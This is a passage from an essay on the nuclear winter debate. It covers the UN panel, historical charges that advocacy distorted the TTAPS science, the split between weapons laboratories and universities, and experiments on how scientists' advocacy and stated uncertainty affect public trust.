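The committee mainly recommended model comparison projects like those used to study global warming. Several groups run different models with the same inputs, so any difference in the results comes from the models. Each stage would then pass a realistic range of values to the next. For nuclear winter, this would help most with fires and plumes, where no two groups have simulated the same city with the same fuel. However, the committee did not rank its recommendations, and it admitted that the list was dauntingly long.

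It asked the NNSA to convene experts on war scenarios and to coordinate the mapping of urban fuel. The agency has fire models and contacts with military planners, but it also funds the laboratory on one side of the soot dispute. Its fuel data will do little to settle that dispute unless researchers on the other side can inspect them.

### The United Nations panel

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), states that the panel will examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war from days to decades afterwards. Unlike the American committee, it must cover radioactivity. The resolution passed with 144 votes, including those of China and eight NATO members, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN. Britain, France and Russia voted against it.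 New India Abroad's *Indian origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* notes that the panel's study is the UN's first broad one on the subject since 1988.

The Japan Times reported that the panel has 21 experts, meets every three months and has seven working groups that examine existing papers. In April 2026 two members took part in a discussion at the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in New York, described in Pugwash's *NPT side event "Effects of a Nuclear War"* (2026). Two days later the panel consulted governments, scientists and campaigners there. It scheduled another session in Geneva for mid-September 2026. The panel has no findings yet, and its report is due at the General Assembly in 2027.

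The panel already has a credibility problem of its own. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor and atomic bomb survivor from Nagasaki whom the panel chose as co-deputy chair, told reporters that it hoped to show nuclear states "through the power of science, that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race". No climate study has shown that, and Turco himself rejected the claim in 1990. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) records that participants at the April consultation also discussed how the panel's findings could serve disarmament negotiations, more than a year before the panel would have any. Three of the nuclear states that Tomonaga hopes to persuade voted against creating the panel, and such remarks make its report easier for them to dismiss.

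## The charges that advocacy shaped the science

Since 1984, critics have accused nuclear winter scientists of campaigning while claiming to report science, and the UN panel now risks a similar accusation. The accusation combines five charges: that TTAPS chose assumptions to get a severe result, cut the uncertainty from the public version, sought publicity before proper review, and attached a disarmament policy to a preliminary result, and that doubters kept quiet for fear of seeming to favour nuclear war. Each charge needs its own evidence, and some are much better supported than others.

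The most quoted version of the complaint comes from Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In a short *Nature* commentary, *Towards a scientific exercise*, Emanuel (1986) wrote that scientists' sense of responsibility for their discoveries had at times "tainted the objectivity" that science depends on. He thought this was most apparent in the recent literature on nuclear winter, "which has become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". He criticised the literature for not quantifying the large uncertainties about fires and smoke, for using highly approximate global models, and for presenting results in popular publications before peer review.

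Emanuel named none of the scientists he was criticising and gave no example of a number that politics had changed. He was introducing a paper by B. W. Golding and colleagues, who had calculated that sunlight could make a fresh smoke plume rise at 20 centimetres a second within 12 hours. Air rising that fast forms cloud, and the rain could remove much of the smoke before it spread across a continent. Emanuel welcomed the paper as a step in turning the subject "from a means of political advocacy to a scientific exercise", so he expected the research to continue. Later that year Russell Seitz, in the newspaper article that WattsUpWithThat reprints, declared the theory dead and quoted Emanuel's criticism as the cause.

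### The choice of assumptions

Seitz accused TTAPS of preferring values at "the worst-case end of the spectrum" for dozens of uncertain inputs because the subject was so grave. He quoted Michael McElroy of Harvard as saying, "They stacked the deck."

He compared the calculation to 40 coin tosses that all had to come up heads, and put the odds close to those of being dealt a royal flush. The odds of 40 heads are about one in a trillion, and those of a royal flush about one in 650,000. The comparison would be misleading even with the right odds, because a coin toss can only succeed or fail, while an estimate can be slightly wrong in either direction. A long chain of estimates makes the answer very uncertain without making a severe answer almost impossible.

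Some of the errors that TTAPS listed in *Science* in 1990 had made their 1983 result too severe, and others had made it too mild. If they had picked numbers to make the result severe, most of the errors should have made it too severe. Their own list is not independent evidence, but the Air Force laboratory's 1984 review also found that they had used median values.

The simplifications in the TTAPS climate model also erred in both directions. Howard Maccabee, the radiation physician who wrote the 1985 *Reason* article, objected that TTAPS spread all the smoke evenly over the hemisphere at the moment the war began. This did exaggerate the darkness, but the model also assumed normal rain, which shortened the predicted cold. According to Maccabee, Edward Teller thought water in the air would clear the smoke much faster than TTAPS assumed. Later three-dimensional models supported Teller's view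 for smoke near the ground and in winter, but contradicted it for large amounts of smoke in summer.

The charge is much stronger for the 100-megaton war, in which TTAPS raised several inputs at once and got nearly ten times as much smoke from city centres as in the baseline. Maccabee noticed in 1985 that TTAPS had "unaccountably" doubled the fuel. The charge also fairly applies to the biologists, who openly chose the "severe" war as their reference case.

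Martin explained the disagreement by what each side thought it had to prove. TTAPS and the biologists wanted to show that a catastrophe was possible, so severe cases were relevant. The critics wanted to know the most likely outcome, and they expected anyone predicting a catastrophe to establish it with high certainty. Both questions are reasonable, but TTAPS had called their baseline values the most probable ones, so critics were entitled to challenge that claim.

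Critics' conclusions could also depend on combining favourable assumptions. Maccabee argued that the climate would hardly change if the war made a tenth as much smoke as TTAPS predicted and rain and other processes made the cloud a third as opaque. The arithmetic is correct, since dividing the TTAPS optical depth of 1.6 by 30 gives about 0.05, which lets through 95 percent of overhead sunlight. But the tenfold reduction alone would let through 85 percent and the threefold reduction alone only 59 percent, so the conclusion depends on both assumptions being true.

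Maccabee also cited the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which put about 200 million tons of particles into the stratosphere and cooled the Northern Hemisphere by only 0.4 to 0.7 °C. Martin records that defenders of nuclear winter replied, correctly, that volcanic particles and soot affect sunlight differently. Joyce Penner of Livermore gave a better reason for caution in *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies*, which compared the published smoke estimates. Given the uncertainty she found in the inputs, a group could reach a severe or a mild result using only values that its colleagues would consider reasonable.

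### The uncertainty that the public did not hear about

George Rathjens, an MIT political scientist, chaired the Council for a Livable World, which campaigned for arms control. Seitz quoted him as calling nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory". Seitz is the only source for the quotation, but Rathjens had no obvious political reason to attack an argument for disarmament.

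His charge concerns what the public heard, and the record supports it. According to Smithsonian magazine, the *Science* paper acknowledged that its model predicted short-term effects on small areas poorly and could not predict changes in weather. *Parade* left out most such doubts, and the speakers at the Washington conference went further. Maccabee quotes Paul Ehrlich telling the audience that there was "no need to hang tough, wait for more research, see what happens". Ehrlich also said there was "simply no question" that the long-term effects of a nuclear war of any size would be catastrophic.

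Sagan kept overstating the certainty of the calculation after other scientists had examined it. When the National Research Council published its report in December 1984, he presented it as an endorsement. Jonathan Katz, a physicist on the council's panel, answered in a letter to the *New York Times* that the report had stressed "the very large uncertainties plaguing all calculations of this phenomenon" and that the problem "does not need partisans claiming that it is settled". The press release also simplified the report. According to Seitz, the report's 193 pages never used the phrase "nuclear winter", but the press release had it in the heading.

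Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer", according to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), an article in the Arms Control Association's magazine. Teller did not directly dispute that the Earth might cool, but argued that too much was uncertain for anyone to know how a nuclear war would alter the climate. He was right about the uncertainty, but it was no reason to expect mild outcomes rather than severe ones. Maccabee drew a more consistent conclusion. He suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union consider a few joint nuclear tests in the open air, near a forest or a simulated city, because the fate of the Earth might depend on the answer.

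Stephen Schneider gave a thoughtful defence of simplifying in an interview about global warming that *Discover* magazine printed in 1989. He described a "double ethical bind". Scientists had to include every doubt and caveat, but he and his colleagues also wanted to reduce a danger. That required public support and therefore media coverage, which favoured frightening scenarios and simple statements with little mention of doubt. He said that no formula could resolve this and that each scientist had to balance being effective with being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both." Critics have often left out that last sentence, which makes the passage read like permission to exaggerate.

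Schneider's bind applies when a caveat would lose the audience. It explains less of what happened in 1983, because some of the missing caveats would hardly have weakened the message. "Between −15 and −25 °C" is barely longer than "−25 °C", and readers would have found it just as alarming. Schneider himself chose candour in 1986, when he and Starley Thompson withdrew the claims about extinction and the threshold in the journal that had printed Sagan's essay.

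The critics dropped qualifications too. In a 2011 letter to *Nature*, Seitz wrote that Sagan had posited "the extinction of Homo sapiens". Sagan had quoted the biologists in *Foreign Affairs* as saying only that the possibility of extinction "cannot be excluded".

### Publicity before review

Maccabee called it very unusual to pay for and launch a publicity campaign before a study appeared. He wrote that most scientists thought this more consistent with stock-market manipulation or a hidden political purpose than with honest inquiry. The critics were right about the order of events, although participants at an invited meeting in April 1983 had already examined the results and the journal's refereeing was finished or under way.

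When Seitz repeated the charge in 1986, the TTAPS scientists defended their peer review in a letter to the *Wall Street Journal* and pointed to later studies that had confirmed their findings. In an unpublished letter to *The National Interest*, the policy magazine that had printed the longer version of Seitz's article, Turco called him "a stock investment consultant" who was "now dabbling in atmospheric physics" and had never been the main author of a refereed paper. Martin found this inaccurate on several points. Seitz held a faculty appointment at Harvard at the time, had been director of technology assessment at his former firm, and had been the main author of refereed work.

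By contrast, the authors reminded readers that the American Physical Society had given them, Crutzen and Birks its Leo Szilard Award. Neither the award nor a rival's thin publication list shows who had read the paper by October 1983. A 1986 letter published in The Christian Science Monitor under the title *Scientists on nuclear winter* answered the same charge by describing a 1985 workshop at the University of Essex, where scientists, including some from the American weapons laboratories, reviewed SCOPE's report. That review was serious, but it covered a different study and took place nearly two years after the *Parade* article.

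The two sides also disputed Seitz's claim that a Soviet scientist had told the modellers at the April 1983 meeting that they were "playing with toys". TTAPS replied that the transcript contained no such remark and that Kosta Tsipis, Seitz's source, "flatly denies the whole thing". Tsipis gave a different account in a January 1987 memo quoted by Martin. He recalled a Russian objecting that climate models could not be used as if the war itself would not disturb the atmosphere, but he believed that Seitz had wrongly applied the remark to three-dimensional models. Sagan telephoned him, and they agreed that Sagan would say, for simplicity, that Tsipis denied having discussed those models with Seitz. In the published letter, this became a denial of everything. Seitz told Martin that he had recorded the original conversation and that its context was clearly one-dimensional models.

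TTAPS's letter therefore misreported its witness on a point where Seitz was largely right. It also relied on a transcript that, by Seitz's account, Sagan had repeatedly refused to release. TTAPS identified the Soviet scientist as V. V. Aleksandrov, who could not be asked about it because he had disappeared in 1985.

The early publicity did some identifiable harm. Seitz complained in 1986 that writers on nuclear strategy had repeatedly cited the biologists' sentence about a probable mass extinction, which appeared in Sagan's essay but not in *Science*. But the fact that publicity came before publication does not show that the climate calculation was wrong. Other groups tested it over the three years after publication and kept part of it.

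### The policy attached to the result

The organisers of the Washington conference wanted to keep policy out of it because their steering committee feared that discussing strategy and politics would "detract from the central scientific message". Martin reproduces an exchange that shows how hard this was. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader asked Sagan whether even a successful first strike would be suicidal. Sagan said this was a policy area that he did not want to discuss at length. When Nader pressed him, he answered that if "Nation A" destroyed the weapons of "Nation B", there was an excellent chance that Nation A had thereby committed suicide.

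Martin compares this to leading people a long way down one of several possible roads and then declining, on principle, to take the last step. SCOPE's scientists were stricter about keeping policy out of their report, but SCOPE's chairman, Sir Frederick Warner, said that anyone who thought they could read it without drawing policy conclusions was "making a big mistake".

Sagan soon took the last step himself in *Foreign Affairs*. Seitz thought this endangered the Western alliance. NATO's policy of flexible response depended on the threat to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet army was winning a conventional war. He argued that if Soviet leaders believed fear of nuclear winter would stop NATO from carrying out the threat, they could exploit their larger conventional forces. Historians have since found that the idea of nuclear winter troubled Moscow too. In a 2014 article, Paul Rubinson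 described how the dissident Vladimir Brodsky and the Moscow Trust Group, an independent peace group, used the idea to oppose Soviet policy. According to Knoblauch (2014), who reviewed the article, the authorities put Brodsky on trial for "aggravated hooliganism".

The same physics could support different policies. To argue for deep cuts, Sagan also had to assume that leaders could not be trusted indefinitely with weapons that might end civilisation. Defenders of the existing arsenals expected leaders to remain as responsible as they had been since 1945. Maccabee, who had led Doctors for Disaster Preparedness, accepted for the sake of argument that cities would produce the dangerous smoke. He concluded that governments should aim at military targets, build smaller and more accurate weapons, and invest in shelters and missile defence. He argued that a freeze on new weapons would keep the largest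 and least accurate ones in service. In *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, Rueter and Kalil found that both hawks and doves had responded to the theory ideologically.

The critics were right that Sagan had attached a policy to a preliminary result, but scientists often have to advise before the evidence is complete. His mistake was to base the policy on the threshold, which was one of the least secure parts of the result and which other modellers had rejected by 1986. The predicted harvest failures, which later models supported, would have been a better basis.

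### The doubters who kept quiet

Seitz thought many scientists had kept their doubts private, perhaps because they did not want opponents to call them "reactionaries or closet Strangeloves". His main evidence was a remark by the Princeton physicist Freeman Dyson, whom he quoted as despairing of setting the record straight and asking, "Who wants to be accused of being in favor of nuclear war?" Martin wrote to the scientists Seitz had quoted and asked whether the quotations were correct.

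| Scientist | Words that Seitz attributed to him | Reply to Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Freeman Dyson | "an absolutely atrocious piece of science" | Did not believe he had said it, but could not prove it |
| Richard Feynman | "I really don't think these guys know what they're talking about" | Could not remember whether it was accurate |
| Jonathan Katz | "Humbug" | Correct |
| Victor Weisskopf | "The science is terrible, but — perhaps the psychology is good" | Did not remember it; may have said "unreliable" |
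| Michael McElroy | "They stacked the deck" | No reply |

Only Katz confirmed his words, and Dyson disowned the one quotation that mentioned fear. The denials are not conclusive either, because they came three years later, when the remarks had become embarrassing. But without Dyson's quotation, the charge has little support beyond a suggestion that Seitz himself qualified with "perhaps".

Weisskopf told Martin that nuclear winter was unproved but "rather plausible", and that he might have said the science was unreliable but the psychology good. If he did say that, he doubted the result but liked its effect on the public. Liking the effect is a more ordinary reason for keeping quiet than fear of being called a warmonger, and it may have been more common.

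Many doubters did publish. Martin's notes list twelve critical articles and letters from 1984 to 1986 in *Ambio*, *Nature* and *Science*, by eight authors including Singer, Teller and Seitz. The first, an editorial by *Nature*'s editor John Maddox, came out on 12 January 1984, less than three weeks after the TTAPS paper. In another, Maddox advised postponing talk of the consequences "until the underlying assumptions are better understood". Katz, who used the word "humbug" in private, objected under his own name in the *New York Times*.

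Critics could still expect harsh treatment, as the letters about Seitz show, and Martin noticed that no scientist who shared Seitz's technical doubts defended him. There was also pressure on the other side, as at NASA's Ames laboratory, where people had feared antagonising the Reagan administration. The letters and articles don't show how many people on either side chose not to speak.

### The critics' politics and the historians' verdicts

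Critics of nuclear winter have also been accused of political motives. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described the attack on nuclear winter as part of a right-wing turn against science. According to Knoblauch's summary, they argue that hardline anticommunists founded the George C. Marshall Institute to oppose the arms control work of the Union of Concerned Scientists, to which Sagan belonged. Shortform's *Nuclear Winter Theory and Merchants of Doubt*, a summary of part of the book, names the physicists Frederick Seitz, Robert Jastrow and Teller as the central figures. In her *New Yorker* essay *The Atomic Origins of Climate Science* (2017), the historian Jill Lepore argues that sceptics of nuclear winter created institutions that later challenged global warming.

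According to bleu255's *1986 The National Interest fall issue with Russell Seitz*, a page on a personal website, Russell Seitz was Frederick Seitz's cousin, and the Marshall Institute partly funded Russell's *National Interest* article. A personal website is weak evidence for the funding claim.

Martin noticed in 1988 that people on both sides were repeating old positions. Ehrlich had warned of environmental disaster in *The Population Bomb*, and Maddox had long attacked such warnings. Singer's earlier calculations had displeased people who feared supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer. Martin thought this history could affect which evidence people noticed and how they treated uncertainty, but he did not think it made anyone wrong.

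Oreskes and Conway's explanation fits Teller and Jastrow much better than it fits Rathjens, Weisskopf or Schneider, none of whom was a hardline anticommunist. It also doesn't answer the technical objections. Singer's argument about the heat that smoke traps had merit whatever he thought of arms control, as did the TTAPS argument about smoke blocking sunlight.

Lawrence Badash's *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), the fullest history, concluded that the theory was plausible but had little effect on policy, according to Knoblauch. In an earlier article, Badash argued that the Reagan administration had turned the theory into an argument for deterrence and missile defence. Rubinson, who was more favourable to the scientists, argued that nuclear winter let people in both countries challenge the "versions of truth" their governments offered. He also objected that Sagan's biographers had treated the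 campaign as "an embarrassing misadventure in an otherwise admirable scientific career".

*Redefining Science* (Rubinson, 2016) argues more broadly that the American government withstood antinuclear scientists partly by redefining science as a strictly technical activity that served national security. If he is right, the demand that scientists stay out of politics was useful to one side of the argument about nuclear weapons. That does not make the demand unreasonable, but critics applied it unevenly. Teller campaigned publicly for American nuclear superiority while accusing Sagan of propaganda. *An Icy Feud in Planetary Science* (Ross, 2022) traces the two men's quarrel to their different ideas of what science was for.

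### Weapons laboratories and universities

In 2025 Ross, a doctoral candidate in history at Georgetown University, wrote that disagreements about nuclear winter have historically followed scientists' institutional affiliations. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found that a nuclear war would severely disrupt the climate, while scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore, which design nuclear weapons, have mostly criticised these findings.

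Ross starts from Sagan's argument that a first strike would be suicidal, which undercuts the case for some of the weapons built for one. In his account, the laboratories benefit from spending on those weapons, so they have an interest in finding a small effect. He adds that the laboratories have far more resources than university scientists but do not collaborate with them, and that laboratory scientists speak of "the nuclear winter community" as though they were outside it. He quotes Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos climate scientist, who told the National Academies committee in 2023 that scientists needed to be "very even handed" because the subject affected national security. Ross objects that preferring moderate estimates to severe ones, whatever the evidence, is itself a bias.

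Ross concedes that neither side was politically neutral, that criticism of the civilian scientists is far from always dubious, and that many uncertainties remain. But he also calls a first-strike posture an apparent "abiding objective" of the weapons scientists. The unscripted remarks of one scientist, Dubey, who had said that national security was not his field, cannot support that claim. Ross's own test of asking who benefits also applies to his article, which appeared in the magazine of an organisation that promotes arms control.

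The results fit his pattern only partly, as the main studies show.

| Study | Institution | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore internal study, 1983 | Weapons laboratory | At least 90% less sunlight; cooling of up to 30 °C in mid-continent |
| Malone and colleagues, 1986 | Weapons laboratory (Los Alamos) | July cooling of 10 to 30 °C; heated smoke stays up |
| Thompson and Schneider, 1986 | Civilian (NCAR) | Milder cooling than in 1983; no real prospect of extinction |
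| Mills and colleagues, 2014 | Civilian | More than two decades of cooling after a regional war |
| Reisner and colleagues, 2018 | Weapons laboratory (Los Alamos) | No nuclear winter after a regional war |
| Wagman and colleagues, 2020 | Weapons laboratory (Livermore) | Cooling only with dense fuel and firestorms |

In the 1980s the weapons laboratories produced some of the best evidence for severe effects, and civilian scientists produced the best-known downward revision. The split that Ross describes is clearest in the dispute that began in 2018, which involves a handful of research groups. A pattern among so few groups could easily come from something other than self-interest. People who fear nuclear weapons may avoid jobs at weapons laboratories, and people who take those jobs may already trust deterrence. The laboratories also have detailed models of explosions and fires, while universities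 have more experience with climate models, so each may rely on the part of the problem it knows best.

A closer test of bias is whether a group's choices all favour its employer. The Los Alamos team's low-fuel suburb and dry air kept soot out of the stratosphere, but counting all the burned fuel as soot raised its soot estimate. Like the TTAPS errors, these choices did not all push the result the same way. The team's climate model also agreed with the civilian models when it started with the same soot, so any institutional bias would have to lie in how the team modelled the fires.

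A laboratory's interests might affect what it publishes more than what it calculates. Livermore finished its severe 1983 estimate before the *Parade* article, but it stayed in an internal study that became public only decades later, according to ohomen171 (2024), a blog that reposted the National Security Archive's announcement. Secrecy is routine at a weapons laboratory, so this does not prove that anyone suppressed an unwelcome result. But it means the published studies may be an incomplete sample of what the laboratories have found, so counting them by employer could mislead in either direction.

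## Experiments on whether advocacy costs scientists trust

Critics of the 1983 campaign assumed that scientists who campaign damage the credibility of science. Historical evidence alone can't show whether this is true, because nobody can observe how the public would have viewed science without the *Parade* article. Social scientists can test the idea on a small scale by writing several versions of a statement by a scientist, having volunteers read one chosen at random, and comparing how the groups rate the scientist. They often express the difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

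### Recommending a policy

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University published the best-known of these experiments in 2017. They asked more than 1,200 American adults to read a biography of Dr Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and one of his Facebook posts. According to Eos, the post had six versions, ranging from a plain finding, that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million, to calls for specific action, such as limiting emissions from coal plants. The version people read made little difference to how they rated Wilson or the scientific community, except that Wilson's credibility dropped slightly when he called for more nuclear power plants.

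The sample of 1,200 was split among six versions, with about 200 readers for each. With groups of that size, researchers would miss a true loss of trust of 0.15 standard deviations about two times in three. The experiment therefore makes a large loss unlikely but cannot rule out a small one. Simon Donner of the University of British Columbia welcomed the findings in a commentary, but warned scientists not to take them as "a green light" to say anything without considering the repercussions. His warning appears in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the publisher's announcement of the study.

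The George Mason group then varied the subject. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) had 2,453 Americans read part of a newspaper opinion piece by Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Wilson either only described the danger or also made a mild or contested proposal. His credibility fell by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, or about 0.27 standard deviations, when he called for a law requiring all Americans to have a yearly flu shot, but rose by 0.26 points when he called for restrictions on coastal building. Mild proposals about severe weather and climate change raised it by almost 0.3 points. The other four proposals made no clear difference.

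The evidence is strongest for the loss over the flu mandate. The three gains met only the usual 5 percent significance threshold, which sometimes happens by chance in a study with eight comparisons. Beall and colleagues suggested that compulsory vaccination affects everyone, whereas few people own coastal land.

Readers trusted Wilson more if they thought he wanted to serve the public, but the flu mandate made them doubt that he did. Thinking that he wanted to persuade people did not lower their trust. Beall and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, in which a persuasive message lowered trust when the researchers had led readers to expect plain information, but raised it when readers expected persuasion. If that holds outside the laboratory, the *Parade* article, which openly asked readers to act, was less likely to lose their trust than the Washington conference,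 whose organisers tried to keep policy out of it.

For *Values in environmental research* (2017), Elliott and colleagues had Americans read about a scientist who had studied BPA, a chemical used in some plastics. Stating a concern for public health reduced trust in the scientist only among readers who shared that concern, and only when the scientist concluded that BPA was harmful. Perhaps the stated concern made a conclusion they welcomed look less independent. But this result comes from one of four subgroups in an online convenience sample, so it is only suggestive.

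In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 Dutch people a text about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version, an invented professor only reported findings. In the other, he also told readers to get rid of their tiles, called for government money and mentioned that he had cleared his own garden. Readers found him slightly more credible when he advocated, mainly because he seemed to care more, although both averages were between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7. The advocacy did not make more readers feel they should act.

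Dutch readers who worried little about climate change trusted the professor slightly less when he campaigned, and those who worried a lot trusted him slightly more. The result is a poor guide to a campaign for disarmament, because plants are uncontroversial and the story about his own garden may have helped his rating as much as the advocacy did.

### Protest and party politics

Thürmer, Braid and colleagues compared activist scientists with scientists who did not campaign at all in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (2026). In their first study, 491 Americans read profiles of two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and another who gave interviews and public lectures. Readers rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65, a gap of 0.15 standard deviations. They agreed with both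 scientists about equally.

The second study, with 636 participants, compared a scientist who only taught and did research with a more extreme activist scientist, whom police had arrested for trying to block freight trains. The gap in perceived expertise grew to 0.63 standard deviations. Trust in the scientist's findings fell from 8.15 to 6.71 out of 10, and trust in the whole field fell by 0.25 standard deviations. The losses were larger among people who already had little trust in science and smaller among people on the left. The arrested scientist's ratings were still well above the middle of the scale.

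Two features of the design probably widened the gaps. Every participant read about both kinds of scientist, which encouraged them to compare the two. In the first study, the activist also wrote that there was no strong divide between their research and their activism, while the other scientist claimed to be "a neutral expert". Participants may have reacted to those statements as much as to the rallies.

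Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, had earlier given 2,856 Americans stories in which an environmental scientist either endorsed a climate protest or took part in it. The protest was either a legal march or civil disobedience. Taking part did not lower the scientist's credibility compared with endorsing the protest, but it did not turn readers against oil and gas drilling either. These results are compatible with the losses Thürmer's group measured, because a scientist who endorses a protest has already taken a side.

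Trust fell most when the advocacy was partisan. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read a summary of *Nature*'s 2020 editorial endorsing Joe Biden for president, and the rest read about the journal's new page design.

Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations, in its impartiality by 0.63, and in American scientists in general by about 0.15. When Zhang offered articles about vaccines and new Covid variants, 37 percent of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for *Nature*'s, but only about 23 percent of those who had read about the endorsement did. Biden supporters' trust barely rose, and there was little sign that anyone changed their mind about the candidates.

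Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been sure it would. This suggests they learned something new about the journal and were not just in a worse mood after reading about politics. But Zhang questioned people only once, so he could not tell whether the distrust lasted. He also did not test whether *Nature* would have lost as much trust by criticising Trump without endorsing his opponent.

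| Study | Participants | What the scientist or journal did | Change in credibility (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotcher and colleagues, 2017 | Over 1,200 Americans | Recommended a climate policy | Almost none; a slight loss for nuclear power |
| Beall and colleagues, 2017 | 2,453 Americans | Made a mild proposal | From about 0 to +0.2 |
| | | Made a contested proposal | From −0.27 (flu shots) to +0.18 (coastal building) |
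| Van Sebille and colleagues, 2026 | 996 Dutch people | Urged greener gardens | Slight gain |
| Thürmer and colleagues, 2026 | 491 Americans | Attended rallies and lobbied | −0.15 |
| | 636 Americans | Was arrested at a protest | −0.63 |
| Dablander and colleagues, 2025 | 2,856 Americans | Joined a protest instead of only endorsing it | None |
| Zhang, 2023 | 4,260 Americans | Endorsed a presidential candidate | −0.85 among Trump supporters, +0.11 among Biden supporters |

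Zhang explained the pattern with Donner's idea that advocacy runs along a scale, from reporting facts to recommending policies to urging political tactics, and that the risk grows as scientists move along it. But the flu mandate and the coastal building limits were both policies, and they had opposite effects. Whether the audience dislikes the proposal seems to matter at least as much as how far the scientist goes. Sagan called for deep cuts in arsenals, a contested policy, but did not endorse a party in the 1983 articles. The experiments therefore suggest a modest loss of trust, mostly among people who opposed disarmament.

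### What people say they want from scientists

Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025). In most countries, most respondents trusted scientists and agreed that scientists should engage more in society and policymaking. Cologna's group wrote that distrust in even a small minority could affect how governments use scientific evidence.

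Public support for advocacy by scientists varies with the question asked and who is answering. According to Thürmer and colleagues, one American survey found that 51 percent wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates, including 67 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans. Van Sebille and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Cologna in which 74 percent of Americans thought climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies. Respondents to that survey also expected such advocacy to make a scientist less objective, though no less honest.

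People approve of advocacy in general more readily than they accept it from their political opponents. *Public perception of scientists* (2023) describes an experiment in which Americans chose between possible scientific advisers with different backgrounds. They preferred politically neutral advisers overall, but both Democrats and Republicans were also drawn to scientists from their own party. Many people also doubt scientists' motives. *There is not one public* (2026) cites a 2016 Pew Research Center survey in which only 23 percent of American adults thought that concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time. Beall's results suggest that such doubts reduce trust in scientists.

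### Admitting uncertainty

Stephen Schneider's "double ethical bind" assumed that doubts and caveats weaken a public message. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested part of this assumption in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). They presented figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain each figure was. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of that loss came when the uncertainty was described in words, such as a remark that the figure might be higher or lower, without a numerical range.

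*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment on Covid statistics with 10,519 people in several countries. Giving a numerical range slightly lowered trust in the figure but did not change trust in its source. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, concluded from the 2020 results in a blog post titled *Paper Summary* that "numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine".

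That advice is sound for a range like the one *Parade* left out. Including it would probably have reduced trust in Sagan very little. It is less clear that the advice applies to the much larger uncertainty about smoke, because the experiments tested ordinary statistics, where the whole range supports roughly the same conclusion. Readers told that the outcome could be anywhere from mild to catastrophic might lose interest or become more alarmed, neither of which is a change in trust.

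### False alarms and revised results

Sagan's critics also feared that a false alarm would make people ignore later warnings. Some of the best evidence comes from weather forecasting, where the same office issues many warnings and people can see which ones were wrong. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. Because they compared regions rather than running an experiment, other differences between the regions may explain part of the result. But they measured deaths, which matter more than questionnaire answers.

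The lesson from tornado warnings is hard to apply to nuclear winter because people in Oklahoma may hear several warnings a year and learn from each, whereas the full nuclear winter prediction has never been tested. The closest thing to a false alarm was Sagan's forecast about the Kuwait fires, which came too late to explain why research had declined.

In *Facets of Trust in Science*, Brohmer, Ceh and colleagues surveyed 564 people in Austria and concluded that the public can still see researchers as ethical and competent when their results are inconsistent. This is mildly encouraging for scientists like Thompson and Schneider, who publicly corrected the early nuclear winter estimates. But the survey dealt with ordinary inconsistencies between results, and people may be less forgiving when the first result frightened them and came with a demand for action.

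### Warnings about AI

Some critics of AI researchers who warn of human extinction argue instead that such warnings draw attention away from harms already happening, such as biased decisions and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Throughout, people were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

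This is good evidence against the idea that an individual reader has a fixed amount of worry to share out. It does not rule out distraction in newspapers or parliaments, where space and time are limited. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern about AI, not trust in AI researchers, so their results cannot show whether the warnings raised or lowered that trust.

### The people the experiments leave out

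In nearly all these experiments, members of the public read a short text by someone they had never heard of and gave their reactions minutes later. Sagan was already famous, and his critics answered him in print, but Beall and colleagues note that their participants saw no opposing view. An opponent's reply might turn a small loss of trust into a large one, or make the scientist's supporters more loyal.

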